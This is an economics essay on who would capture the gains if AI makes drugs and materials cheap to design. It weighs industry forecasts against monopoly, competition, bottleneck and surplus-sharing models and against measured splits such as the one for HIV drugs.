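# Who captures the gains if AI makes drugs and materials cheap to design

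## The abundance claim and the path from a design to a buyer

Drug discovery and materials science both begin with a search, whether for a molecule that acts on a disease or a compound that stores more charge or withstands more heat. For most of the history of both fields, chemists made and tested thousands of candidates to find a few worth keeping. Machine-learning systems now do much of that searching on a computer. A drug or material counts as "AI-designed" when such a system proposed its structure or substantially improved it.

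If AI makes drugs and materials cheap to design, the gains could go to the patient or carmaker who uses the product, the insurer or taxpayer who pays for it, the company that develops it, the factory that makes it, or the firm that owns the AI. The heads of two leading AI companies have forecast gains so large that most of humanity will share in them.

### The claims

The fullest statement of the abundance claim is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He guessed that AI could deliver "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years", including the end of most cancers and nearly all natural infectious disease. The 5 to 10 years begin only once "powerful AI" exists, which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and running as millions of copies. He expects such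 a system to work as a biologist would, choosing experiments and directing robots or people to carry them out.

Amodei does not assume that clinical trials will disappear. Cells, animals and people take time to respond, so he doubts that anyone could fit a century of progress into a single year. He blames bureaucracy for some of the delay in trials, but he thinks much of it comes from having to "rigorously evaluate drugs that barely work or ambiguously work". The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and a trial needs many patients to detect so small an effect. A drug that works very well needs fewer patients and gets faster review. Regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. If a drug took about a year from start to finish, and many went through at once, his forecast could hold. The forecast therefore depends heavily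 on AI producing drugs with much larger effects, not just more drugs of the usual strength.

Anthropic has since put the idea to investors. In its share prospectus, quoted in Turner (2026), *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, the company writes of "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's disease and heart disease. Amodei went further and told investors that AI could make such diseases "relics of the past" within a decade. Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, reported that doctors and the German politician Karl Lauterbach called that timetable impossible. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review objected that a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing and that no algorithm can skip them. That figure comes from drugs of ordinary effectiveness, so it doesn't fully answer Amodei's argument about highly effective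 ones. The objection is stronger for slow diseases, because a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's has to run long enough to see who develops the disease, however good the drug is.

Amodei writes that he has less confidence in AI's ability to reduce inequality than in its ability to invent things, and that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if rich countries gained and poor ones did not. He guesses that "a good fraction (maybe 50%)" of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries in 5 to 10 years, given a huge effort by governments and philanthropists. He is more hopeful about inequality inside rich countries, partly because voters there will demand access and partly because "markets are typically good at bringing down the cost of high-value technologies". His example is the mobile phone. The comparison needs more support than he gives it, because a new drug usually has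 only one seller for years, while phones have had many competing sellers for decades.

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that Google's parent, Alphabet, spun out. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He told Wired, in remarks that Fortune (2025) quoted, that if everything goes well, AI should bring an era of "radical abundance". When Perrigo (2025) pressed him on what he meant, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Hassabis talked mostly about materials and energy. He said that solving fusion, batteries and superconductors should bring the cost of energy to "basically zero", which would then make desalinated water cheap too. He had told Perrigo in 2022 that such a world should have "less room for inequality". Perrigo objected that land would still be finite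 and that people could still amass fortunes. Hassabis granted that some things are finite and that politics would have to deal with power, and said he had not spent much time on how redistribution would happen.

He has been more specific about drugs. He said in an interview that moving discovery from the laboratory bench to the computer could make it "1,000 times more efficient" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*). In a conversation at Stanford published in June (McDowell, 2026), he spoke of the cost falling from billions of dollars to tens of millions, "maybe single millions". Isomorphic could then earn its money on the diseases of rich countries and find cures for neglected diseases without needing a return on them. He called this a dream. In the same conversation, he asked how everyone would benefit from a post-scarcity world and said that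 answers were needed now.

Santoro (2026) puts the cost of bringing one drug to market at roughly $2.6 billion, and most of that goes on clinical trials and on the drugs that fail in them. Cutting the cost to tens of millions would therefore require cheap trials or far fewer failures, as well as cheap design.

### Three propositions

These forecasts run together three propositions that can be true or false separately:

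1. *Design becomes cheap.* Finding a molecule or material with the wanted properties takes much less money and time than it did.
2. *Products become cheap.* Buyers pay much less for the finished drug or material.
3. *The benefits spread widely.* People at most income levels, in most countries, get the use of it.

There is already some evidence that AI can make drug design cheap. Insilico Medicine, an AI drug company, reports going from choosing a target to having a candidate ready for safety tests in about eighteen months, for about $2.6 million. Santoro puts the traditional time at four to six years. But a drug that took a week to design can still sell for $100,000 a year if only one company is allowed to sell it.

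A high price doesn't always keep people from getting a drug. A national health service can buy the drug at that price and give it out for free, so patients across the country benefit and taxpayers pay. Conversely, a pill that costs pennies doesn't help someone who has no clinic to diagnose them.

AlphaFold, Hassabis's favourite precedent, shows that wide and free distribution depends heavily on the kind of product. DeepMind gave away the system's predicted structures for some 200 million proteins. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis said that three million researchers in 190 countries use AlphaFold. He also described work with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, a non-profit whose researchers could start from a predicted structure instead of spending years establishing one. This design information spread widely and at no charge, but it costs almost nothing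 to copy and enters near the start of a long process.

### How a drug reaches a patient

Drug development starts with a *target*, usually a protein whose activity a drug might block or increase to change the course of a disease. Much of the knowledge about targets comes from university laboratories, which governments and charities fund through grants.

The next step is to find a *molecule*. Chemists, or now AI models, design structures that should bind to the target, and a laboratory makes the promising ones and tests them on proteins and cells. The developer may use its own staff or hire an AI firm, which typically receives some mix of an upfront payment at signing, milestone payments if the project meets agreed goals, and a royalty on eventual sales. Santoro argues that drugs fail either because the molecule is wrong or because the biological bet behind it is wrong, and that AI has largely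 dealt with the first problem but done very little about the second.

*Animal tests* follow, to find out whether the molecule is toxic and at what dose. Contract laboratories do much of this for a fee. If the regulator is satisfied with the results, human trials can begin. *Phase 1* gives the drug to a small group of people to check its safety. *Phase 2* is the first real test of whether it helps patients, and *Phase 3* is the large trial that must confirm the effect. Throughout these years the developer pays hospitals, doctors and trial contractors, whether or not the drug works. Small companies often run short of money at this stage and sell or license the drug to a large one.

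The developer then submits its results for *approval* to the Food and Drug Administration in the United States, or to its counterparts elsewhere, and pays the agency a fee for the review. *Manufacture* takes place in the company's own plants or a contractor's. The company also needs people to sell the drug. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review listed sales forces of several thousand, factories and regulatory staff among the things a drug company has to build.

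Money starts to come in from buyers only at the *payment* stage. In rich countries, a public health service or an insurer usually pays most of the bill, using taxes or premiums, while patients in poor countries often pay for themselves. Wholesalers and pharmacies keep a margin. In the United States, firms called pharmacy benefit managers also negotiate rebates for insurers, so the net price the maker receives can be well below the published list price.

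### How a material reaches a factory

Most new materials don't need anything like a Phase 3 trial, but their path to a buyer isn't short either. To find a new compound for a battery's cathode (its positive electrode), a model first produces a *predicted structure*, which gives the atoms in the crystal, their arrangement, and whether that arrangement should be stable. A chemist then tries to make the compound, a step called *synthesis*. Some predicted compounds can't be made, and others form only as part of a mixture. Research grants or a company's own budget pay for this work, and the money goes to laboratory staff, instrument makers and perhaps the supplier of the model.

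*Qualification* means convincing a customer. A battery maker builds trial cells and charges and discharges them for months to see how quickly they fade and whether they overheat. A carmaker may then test whole battery packs. The would-be supplier pays for samples and engineers throughout, with no guarantee of an order. *Scale-up* means taking production from grams to tonnes. Equipment makers and construction firms earn money from this stage, which often reveals problems that nobody noticed in the laboratory, such as impurities or an expensive ingredient.

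The *sale* of a new material is usually a contract between two manufacturers for a set number of tonnes at a price per kilogram. A driver who buys an electric car never sees a price for the cathode. No insurer covers the purchase, and regulators don't give the seller a period of exclusivity as they do for a new drug, so the inventor relies on patents, secrecy and manufacturing skill. Ingredients and energy also make up a much larger share of the price of a bulk material than of a typical patented pill. This matters for "radical abundance" because even with a perfect battery design, someone must still buy the metals and build the plant.

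### One pill, with and without competitors

An invented drug can illustrate the economic terms. Suppose that 100 people have a disease that one course of pills cures. Sixty of them value the course at $1,000 each, meaning that they, or an insurer on their behalf, would pay up to that much. The other 40 value it at $400 each. Once the factory is running, one more course costs $10 to make, which is the *marginal cost*.

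A *patent* gives the inventor the right to stop others from making or selling the invention, usually for 20 years from filing. Companies tend to file before human trials start, so the trials use up a good part of the 20 years. *Regulatory exclusivity* is a separate protection that prevents the regulator from approving copies for a fixed period, whether or not a patent is still in force. In the United States, the basic period is five years for a new small-molecule drug, which chemists can make by ordinary synthesis, and twelve for a biological drug, which comes from living cells.

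While these protections last, there is one seller. Suppose it charges $900 and 60 of 100 people buy the drug. When the protections end, other manufacturers can sell *generics*, which are copies of a small-molecule drug. (The near-equivalent for a biological drug is a *biosimilar*.) Suppose competition among them lowers the price to $20 and all 100 people buy the drug.

| | One seller, price $900 | Generics, price $20 |
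|---|---|---|
| People treated | 60 | 100 |
| Producer surplus (revenue minus the cost of making the pills) | $53,400 | $1,000 |
| Consumer surplus (what the pills are worth to buyers, minus what they pay) | $6,000 | $74,000 |
| Social surplus (the two together) | $59,400 | $75,000 |

The single seller has no reason to cut its price from $900 to $400 and treat everybody, because its producer surplus would fall from $53,400 to $39,000. So 40 people go without a drug that costs $10 to make. Producer surplus is not the same as profit, however, because the inventor still has to recover what it spent on design, trials and other drugs that failed. Without the prospect of the surplus, it might never have begun.

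The table does not include the cost of design. If AI cut that cost to zero and prices stayed the same, every figure in the table would stay the same, and the saving would go first to whoever had been paying for the design. Buyers would gain only if the lower cost led to some other change, such as a rival bringing out a second drug for the same disease, or a company developing a drug that would not have existed at the old cost.

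### Who could keep the gains

Quite a few parties stand somewhere along the two paths, and each could gain in its own way.

| Claimant | Form a gain could take |
|---|---|
| Patients and other final buyers | Lower prices, better products, or a treatment where none existed |
| Insurers, health services and the taxpayers behind them | Smaller drug bills, or less spending on hospital care |
| Drug companies, large and small | Cheaper research, and more products to sell under protection |
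| AI companies | Software fees, upfront payments, milestones and royalties, or sales of their own drugs |
| Makers of generics and biosimilars | Margins on a larger number of drugs to copy |
| Producers of materials, and manufacturers that build with them | Lower costs, or a product that rivals cannot match |
| Trial contractors, contract factories and suppliers of scarce ingredients | More work, and higher fees if capacity is short |
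| Wholesalers, pharmacies and pharmacy benefit managers | Margins and a share of rebates |
| Universities and public research funders | Royalties, where they hold patents |

Investors and employees gain through the firms they own or work for. The rows also overlap, since every taxpayer is sometimes a patient and Isomorphic is both an AI company and a drug developer. Newsroom America reports that Anthropic has been buying biotechnology companies, and according to CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* (2026), curing diseases is part of its plan for turning a profit. Universities may have the strongest case that they were not paid for their contribution. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis said AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 protein structures that academic laboratories had worked out over fifty years. He gave this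 as one reason for releasing its predictions free.

### Why the evidence is indirect

A direct test of who captures the gains would follow an AI-designed drug from its launch until some years after generics arrived, recording what each party paid and received. No AI-designed drug has got far enough for this. Santoro wrote in 2026 that AI discovery had yet to produce an approved medicine, and that the first AI-designed drugs were only then reaching Phase 3. Lichtenberg reported that Isomorphic hoped in February 2026 to start clinical trials by the end of the year. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding on 17 November, it was still describing preclinical results and a move towards its first trials.

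Approval of an AI-designed drug next year would provide little evidence about who captures the gains, because prices under a new patent are a poor guide to prices a decade later, when copies are on sale. Even a complete record would have to be compared with what would have happened without AI, which might have been a later drug, a worse one, or the same molecule designed by a human chemist.

That leaves other kinds of evidence, all imperfect. Economic theory can show who gains under stated assumptions about competition, but not which assumptions will hold. Economists have measured how the value of some past drugs was divided between makers and buyers, but those drugs date from a time when design was expensive. The trial and patent records of AI-designed molecules help show how much of the path has become cheaper and how well companies can protect the results, though they contain no prices.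 Data on what happens when generics or rival brands enter a market do include prices, again for drugs that people designed. The histories of HIV medicines, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and battery materials cover the whole path from innovation to users, including the politics, but each is a single case. The contracts that AI firms and drug makers are signing now show how they expect to divide the money, although the headline sums include milestone payments that may never come due.

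## What economic theory predicts when design becomes cheap

### One seller

The only seller of a drug sets its price based on how many buyers it would lose by charging more and how much it costs to make another course of treatment. Past spending on research affects neither. Economists call that spending a sunk cost because the money is gone whatever price the company picks. Two companies with the same drug and the same buyers would charge the same price even if one had spent $2 billion on research and the other almost nothing.

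In a standard textbook example, demand follows the line P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of courses people buy in a year, and production costs nothing. Nobody buys at a price of 100, and 100 people buy at a price of zero. The seller's revenue is (100 − Q) × Q, which is largest when Q is 50, so it charges 50 and earns 2,500 a year. The 50 buyers value the course at between 50 and 100, and their consumer surplus is 1,250. The other 50 people would have paid something, but less than 50, so they go without. They lose another 1,250 in value that nobody else receives, which economists call deadweight loss.

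If each course cost 20 to make, the most profitable price would be 60. Cheaper design doesn't directly change the most profitable price, and it lowers the price of an existing drug only by bringing in rivals.

Cheaper design can also make it profitable to develop drugs that nobody would otherwise develop. Suppose demand for a rarer disease's drug is P = 60 − Q. A single seller can earn at most 900, by charging 30, so no company would spend 1,000 to develop it. If cheaper design cuts the development cost to 570, a company will develop the drug, and buyers will gain 450 even at the monopoly price.

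Drug monopolies also end. Suppose the seller has 12 years of protection left at launch, after which free competition drives the price to zero, the cost of production. At a continuously compounded discount rate of 5%, those 12 years account for about 45% of the drug's value over all future time. The innovator gets half of that, or 23% of the potential surplus. Buyers get 66%, most of it after the monopoly ends, and 11% is lost. If cheap design let equally good rivals in after six years, and competition with them drove the price to zero, the innovator's share would fall to 13% and the buyers' would rise to 81%.

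These shares hold only if people use the drug forever. If something better replaces it after 20 years, the innovator's share rises to 36% and the buyers' falls to 46%, because buyers get only eight years of cheap copies. The economist William Nordhaus estimated the split for American business as a whole and found a far smaller share for innovators.

### Several sellers

Now suppose several companies have different but equally good molecules for the same disease, each with its own patent. In the standard model of such a market, Cournot competition, each firm decides how much to sell while taking its rivals' sales as given. If its rivals sell R courses, a firm is left with 100 − R of the demand, and it earns the most by selling half of that. When *n* firms all do this, each sells 100/(*n* + 1) courses, the price is 100/(*n* + 1), and each earns 10,000/(*n* + 1)².

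| Sellers | Price | Each seller earns | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| 2 | 33 | 1,111 | 2,222 |
| 3 | 25 | 625 | 2,813 |
| 4 | 20 | 400 | 3,200 |
| 5 | 17 | 278 | 3,472 |

For simplicity, this example assumes that all sales happen in one period. If it costs 1,000 to develop a drug and bring it to market, two firms enter and earn 1,111 each before that cost. A third stays out because its entry would reduce each firm's earnings to 625. If cheaper design cuts the cost of entry by 43%, to 570, the third firm enters and the price falls from 33 to 25. Buyers gain 590, but the firms' combined profit after entry costs falls from 222 to 165.

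The third firm takes most of its sales from the first two. It spends 570 on development, but its arrival adds only 243 to social surplus. Economists call this business stealing, and besides wasting money, it can discourage pioneering research. Suppose the first company pays 1,000 to prove that a target works, and AI then lets two followers design rival molecules and enter for 500 each. The first company earns 625, less than it spent, and would not have started had it foreseen their entry. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, raises the possibility that AI could similarly slow or even end growth across the whole economy by making business stealing worse, if some steps in innovation still need human researchers.

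The model also assumes that rivals do not compete too hard on price. If two firms with identical drugs cut their prices to the cost of production, neither recovers what it spent to enter the market. A second firm that expects this stays out, and the monopoly survives no matter how cheap design becomes.

### When trials are most of the cost

The 1,000 in the example covers everything a firm must spend before its first sale. A third firm would earn 625, so free design brings it in only if design makes up at least 375 of the 1,000. If design is 430 and trials are 570, the third firm enters and the price falls. If design is 50 and trials are 950, it stays out, the price stays at 33, and the two existing firms each keep an extra 50. Real drugs look closer to the second case, if Santoro is right that trials and failures take most of the money.

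Revenue from successful drugs has to cover the cost of failed ones. Suppose that each attempt costs 5 to design and 95 to test, and that one in ten works. A success then costs 1,000 on average, and free design would save 50 of it. If AI instead left the cost of design unchanged but doubled the success rate to one in five, a success would cost 500 less. That saving is enough to bring in the third firm, so buyers would gain far more from the higher success rate than from free design.

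Hospitals could also capture the saving if trial places are scarce. Suppose design is free and dozens of companies hold equally good molecules that are sure to work, but hospitals can test only two. A trial place is worth 1,111 to the company that gets it, so companies will bid up to about that much. Almost all the profit then goes to the hospitals, and patients still pay 33.

### Who owns the next step

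In 1986 the economist David Teece published a paper with a general theory of cases like this. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper, starts with companies that invented something important and failed to profit from it. One was EMI, a British records and electronics company whose engineer Godfrey Hounsfield developed the CAT scanner and shared a Nobel Prize for it. EMI brought the scanner to the United States in 1973, lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight. The machine was so complex that hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing, which EMI could not supply. General Electric and Technicare already sold and serviced medical equipment, and they could copy the scanner's essential features. EMI was also unlucky, because new federal controls on hospital spending shrank the market just as its rivals arrived.

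According to Teece, who profits from an invention depends first on how easily others can copy it. An inventor with an ironclad patent can license it, or take its time building a factory and a sales force. Universal Oil Products, a pure research firm, earned its income by licensing the oil-refining processes it developed. Where copying is easy, profit depends on the complementary assets the product needs. Some of these are generic, like the ordinary machinery that makes running shoes, and their owners have little bargaining power because the inventor can go elsewhere. Specialised assets, such as a distribution network or a dedicated plant, are much harder to replace. If one company controls such an asset and the inventor has no real protection, "all of the profits from the innovation could conceivably accrue" to the asset's owner. Teece thought such a complete monopoly was rare, but milder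 cases are common. Cardiac pacemakers were easy to imitate, so the companies with the best access to specialised marketing won. When Dow Chemical began making rigid polyurethane foam in the 1960s, small firms with lower costs soon copied it.

New drugs fit this theory less well than materials do, because Teece counted new chemical products among the few things that patents protect fairly well. An AI firm with a strong patent on a molecule is in a better position than EMI was. But a patent on one molecule doesn't stop a rival from selling a different molecule that does the same job. If AI can supply ten good molecules for every target, a company that can run the trial can choose among ten sellers, and none of them can charge much.

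Teece advised inventors with weak protection to secure the scarce assets for themselves, if possible before announcing the invention. Anthropic's reported purchases of biotechnology companies would fit that advice, though a company might buy them for other reasons, such as their data or staff.

### The weak-link argument

Economists have reached a similar conclusion from models of growth. Aghion and colleagues treat production as a set of tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, so more of one can't make up for a shortage of another. They call this a "weak link" production function. In a simple version with two tasks, design (D) and testing (T), output is 1/(1/D + 1/T). With both at 10, output is 5. Raising design alone to 100 lifts output to 9.1, and more design can't lift it past 10.

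The argument applies to income as well as output. As design becomes abundant, its price falls and a growing share of spending goes to testing. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over nearly every task in the economy, yet workers still earn about two-thirds of all income because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive. Charles Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that bottlenecks in general are "the source of scarcity and hence earn high returns". He points out that computers are everywhere, but their prices have fallen so fast that they account for less than 5% of American value added, which shows that a transformative technology need not earn a large share of income.

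Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applied the model to research itself. Suppose machines of all kinds account for a third of a research budget. If they became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress would speed up only 2.25 times. If AI could do only half of those tasks, with microscopes and other equipment still needed for the rest, the speed-up would be 1.44 times. The share of researchers' own tasks that AI can take over matters much more. If AI were infinitely good at everything it did and took over a quarter of them, progress could be up to four times faster, and at 90% it could be 225 times faster. Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years is a tenfold speed-up, which on these assumptions requires AI to take over about half of what human researchers do.

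All these multiples assume a particular bottleneck strength, taken from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. That study measured what happened when the people on a project varied, not the machines, but Jones argues that the same principles apply to machines. He expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, and thinks they may be modest in drug development, where much of the work is experiments.

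Estimates differ on how long the weak links will last. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that if the set of automated tasks had frozen in 1950, American business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Most of the gain came from automating new tasks, and relatively little from improving machines at old ones. They used ChatGPT to identify which tasks had been automated and when, a step they call "heroic". Their projections run from growth of 2.5% a year by 2075, if AI continues the historical pattern, to an explosion of incomes around 2060, if the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects automation to come earlier and so forecasts much faster growth, at least 30% a year by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk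 past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to this question of bottlenecks.

The dispute is narrower for drugs, because even if an economy automated most of its tasks, it could still take years to learn whether a pill prevents dementia.

### Testing as the scarce resource

Several recent papers predict that physical testing will hold science back. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a "scarcity inversion" in which hypotheses, code and analysis become plentiful while experiments and well-supported conclusions stay scarce. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) warns that without heavy investment in laboratories, automating ideas will only move the backlog to physical experiments. It adds that clinical trials depend on a limited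 number of volunteers, and that AI could make the shortage worse. Treatments tailored to small groups of patients split the pool of volunteers, so each trial takes longer to fill.

There is already some sign of a backlog. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported a growing stock of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to verify AI output. The survey covers all of science, not drugs or materials in particular. The last two papers come largely from Google and Google DeepMind, which sell AI for generating ideas and so have little reason to understate what ideas alone can achieve.

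Scarcity does not guarantee that anyone earns income from it, however. A contract laboratory can raise its fees when demand exceeds its capacity, but high fees also encourage others to build laboratories. Trial volunteers may be the scarcest input of all, and nobody auctions their participation. A shortage of volunteers could therefore delay trials, making patients wait longer and costing companies years of patent life, without anyone gaining. The simple claim that profit moves to the bottleneck is incomplete, because Teece's theory requires an owner who can refuse access.

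### The case against

One objection is that AI will make the later steps cheaper too. DeBardeleben acknowledges that choosing and checking ideas both involve reasoning, so capable AI should reduce the cost of both. He replies that no model can supply a measurement nobody has made, which is true, but AI can reduce the number of measurements needed. Tomašev and colleagues describe systems that search health records for suitable trial patients, predict which drugs will fail before anyone pays to test them, and run standard experiments in automated laboratories. They also point to genome sequencing, a physical process whose cost has fallen by several orders of magnitude.

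Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives a small example of better selection. Gary Peltz of Stanford chose two existing drugs that he thought might treat liver scarring, and the company's Co-Scientist system chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped and two of Co-Scientist's did. This kind of improvement would matter, but a cell test of five drugs cannot show that AI will raise the success rate in patients.

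Amodei argues that stronger drugs could be tested in smaller trials. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug twice as effective needs about a quarter as many. If trial costs in the earlier example fell in the same proportion, from 950 to about 240, and design were free, the market could support five sellers at a price of 17. Real savings would be smaller, since regulators also need enough patients to detect rare side effects.

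Another objection is that profit does go to the scarce step, but that the scarce step is the AI itself. In the earlier example, an AI system doubles the success rate and saves 500 on every successful drug. If one company owns the only such system, it can charge each developer almost 500 to use it. Entry still costs about 1,000, so two firms sell the drug at 33, and the AI company keeps nearly the whole saving. If two companies own equally good systems and compete for customers, the fee falls towards the cost of running them. A third drug company then enters, and the drug's price drops to 25.

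The evidence on which case is more likely comes mostly from other fields. DeBardeleben reports that an unreleased internal OpenAI model produced 372 families of mathematical results when given about 4,000 open problems. The owner of such a model could keep it for its own drug research. But the model's lead over rivals would have to last long enough to matter, and a drug takes years to reach the market. Private data might give a longer advantage. Tomašev and colleagues note that experimental results held by companies can have high commercial value, and that researchers without access to them may repeat old failures. Large drug companies hold many such results, which would favour them over the models' owners.

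### Predictions to check

The theory gives several predictions that evidence from real markets could contradict:

1. A patented drug with no close rival will not become cheaper because it was cheaper to design. An AI-designed drug will sell for about as much as an equally useful one that people designed.
2. Prices will fall as sellers multiply, and the first few rivals will make the most difference. In the Cournot example the second seller takes 17 off the price, and the fifth takes off only 3.
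3. If design was the main barrier to entry, more approved drugs will compete for each disease, and they will arrive sooner after the first. If trials were the barrier, AI-designed candidates will multiply much faster than approvals.
4. As good designs become common, AI firms will get a smaller share of the value of each drug, and companies with trial capacity, factories and sales forces will get more. A lasting rise in the AI firms' share would suggest that the best models are themselves scarce.
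5. Inventors will keep more of the profit from drugs than from materials, where patents often protect less and low-cost manufacturing counts for more.
6. If patent holders let many manufacturers make a product, its price will fall towards the cost of production. If one company controls a step that all the others need, a cheap or even free idea can still lead to an expensive product.

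## Measured splits between innovators, patients and health systems

### American business as a whole

In the earlier example of a drug with 12 years of protection left, the innovator kept 23% of the potential surplus. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that American innovators as a group kept about 2.2%.

He began with a pricing rule. Suppose every firm in an industry makes a product at cost C0 and competition holds the price at C0 too. One firm then finds a way to make it for less, at cost C1. Its new price is

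P1 = C1 + a(C0 − C1)

where *a* is the appropriability ratio, the fraction of the saving that the innovator can keep at first. If the cost falls from $100 to $80 and *a* is 7%, the price falls to $81.40. The innovator keeps $1.40 of the $20 saving, and buyers get $18.60.

The innovator's part then shrinks as rivals copy the idea, patents run out and better products appear. Nordhaus assumed that it decays at a constant yearly rate, *L*. With *L* at 20%, a share that starts at 7% is down to about 1% after ten years. New innovations keep arriving while the profits from old ones fade, so if productivity grows at a steady rate *h*, the profit margin settles at

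m = ah/(L − h)

To estimate *a*, Nordhaus measured how much profits rose when productivity grew faster, using official data on American non-farm business from 1948 to 2001. Eight versions gave values from about 6% to 10%, and he settled on roughly 7%. He could not estimate *a* and *L* separately from the data, so he set *L* at 20%, which is consistent with how long patent owners keep paying to renew their patents. He then added up profits and benefits over all future years to get the 2.2%. Other assumptions gave estimates between 1.3% and 3.3%.

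Under the margin formula, faster innovation would raise profits even if innovators still started with only 7% of each improvement. With productivity growing at 1.8% a year, the margin is 0.07 × 0.018/0.182, or about 0.7%. At 10% a year it is 7%, so profits would be ten times as large relative to costs. A boom in the profits of AI or drug companies would therefore not, on its own, show that buyers were getting a smaller part of the gains. But faster innovation would probably also make existing products obsolete sooner. If *L* doubled to 40%, the margin at 10% growth would be only 2.3%.

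Nordhaus applied the same reasoning to the internet boom. If the new computer, software and communications firms had been able to keep a large share of the value they created, their extra profits could have justified a rise of about $5.8 trillion in their market value, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they kept 7% of that value, the justified rise would be $410 billion.

An average for the whole economy may be a poor guide to drugs. It includes improvements that nobody can own, such as better weather forecasts, and industries such as farming, where productivity has grown quickly without making farmers rich. Nordhaus named pharmaceuticals as an exception, an industry that seems to capture "a substantial fraction" of the value of its new products while patents last, and sometimes afterwards.

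He also counted only profits above a normal return on research spending. By this definition, a drug company that earned back its research costs plus a normal return would have no innovation profits, however high its prices. Most studies of drugs measure producer surplus, which doesn't subtract research costs, so they would find a larger share for the same company.

### HIV drugs in the United States

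In *Who Benefits from New Medical Technologies?*, Philipson and Jena (2005) measured the split for the HIV drugs that reached the American market from 1987 onwards. They estimated life expectancy after infection for people infected in each year from 1980 to 2000, and compared it with that of someone infected in 1979. It rose from 19 years to 34. They valued the added years at nearly $1.4 trillion in total, assuming that another 40,000 Americans would become infected every year in future.

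The estimate of the companies' gains assumed that sales would stay at their 2000 level forever, which gave $74 billion after discounting. Subtracting 15% for production costs left the companies with about $63 billion. Patients gained $1.33 trillion, so the companies got about 5% of the social surplus.

This result depends heavily on the value assigned to a year of life. The $63 billion comes from sales figures, so it doesn't change with that value. If the added survival were worth half as much, the makers' share would rise to about 9%, and at a quarter of the value, to about 19%. Philipson and Jena used a formula that ties the value of longer life to income. For a person infected in 2000, it gave about $740,000, close to the $836,000 they got by counting each life year at $100,000. They noted that Americans with HIV had lower incomes than average, so standard figures might overstate what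 those patients would pay, but they still used average national income in the formula.

Other assumptions could bias the estimated split in either direction. Assuming that the drugs sell at patented prices for ever would overstate the makers' gains. Philipson and Jena may also have overstated patients' gains by crediting the drugs with all of the improvement in survival, although other care for people with HIV had improved too. They did not subtract the companies' research costs or the public research budget for HIV, which was about $2 billion in 2000. They also left out patients in poor countries, where HIV drugs later sold for a small fraction of the American price.

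The "patients" who got the $1.33 trillion include taxpayers. Public programmes funded nearly half of American spending on these drugs from 1997 onwards, and the people who lived longer are counted together with the taxpayers who paid for much of the medicine.

Philipson and Jena concluded that patients and health plans were getting "too good a deal" in the short run, and that makers needed a larger share to do enough research. The Milken Institute, an American think tank, gave Philipson financial support for the work. The makers' 5% share is not enough evidence for Philipson and Jena's conclusion, because a small share of a huge value can still pay for the research. They would have needed to show how many more drugs a larger share would have produced.

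Later studies of other medicines, including cholesterol-lowering statins, used broadly similar methods and put the manufacturers' share between 2% and 41%. Woods, Fox and two other health economists at the University of York reported this range in *Estimating the shares of the value of branded pharmaceuticals accruing to manufacturers* (2021) and argued that the earlier studies had all missed a cost.

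### Care that new drugs displace

The government sets the budget of England's National Health Service (NHS), so money the NHS spends on a new drug is not available for nurses, operations or older drugs. Other patients lose some health as a result. Economists call this lost health the drug's "health opportunity cost" and the treatment those patients miss "displaced care". They use quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) to measure both the health gained from the drug and the health other patients lose. One QALY is a year of life in full health, or two years at half of full health.

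The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new drugs the NHS should pay for. Until this year its threshold was generally £20,000 to £30,000 for each quality-adjusted life year (QALY) a drug added, and about £50,000 for some drugs that extend life near its end. Companies have good reason to charge as much as the threshold allows. But research on NHS spending suggests that existing services produce a QALY for about £15,000. If so, a drug that costs £30,000 per QALY displaces two QALYs for every one it provides.

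Woods and colleagues worked through the example of a hypothetical drug that gives each patient half a QALY and costs nothing to make. A thousand patients start treatment every year. The patent lasts ten years, after which the price falls to the cost of production.

| | Threshold of £15,000 | Threshold of £30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per patient under patent | £7,500 | £15,000 |
| QALYs gained per patient | 0.5 | 0.5 |
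| QALYs displaced per patient under patent | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Net effect per patient under patent | 0 | −0.5 |
| Net effect per patient after the patent | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Manufacturer's share over 100 years | 30% | 60% |

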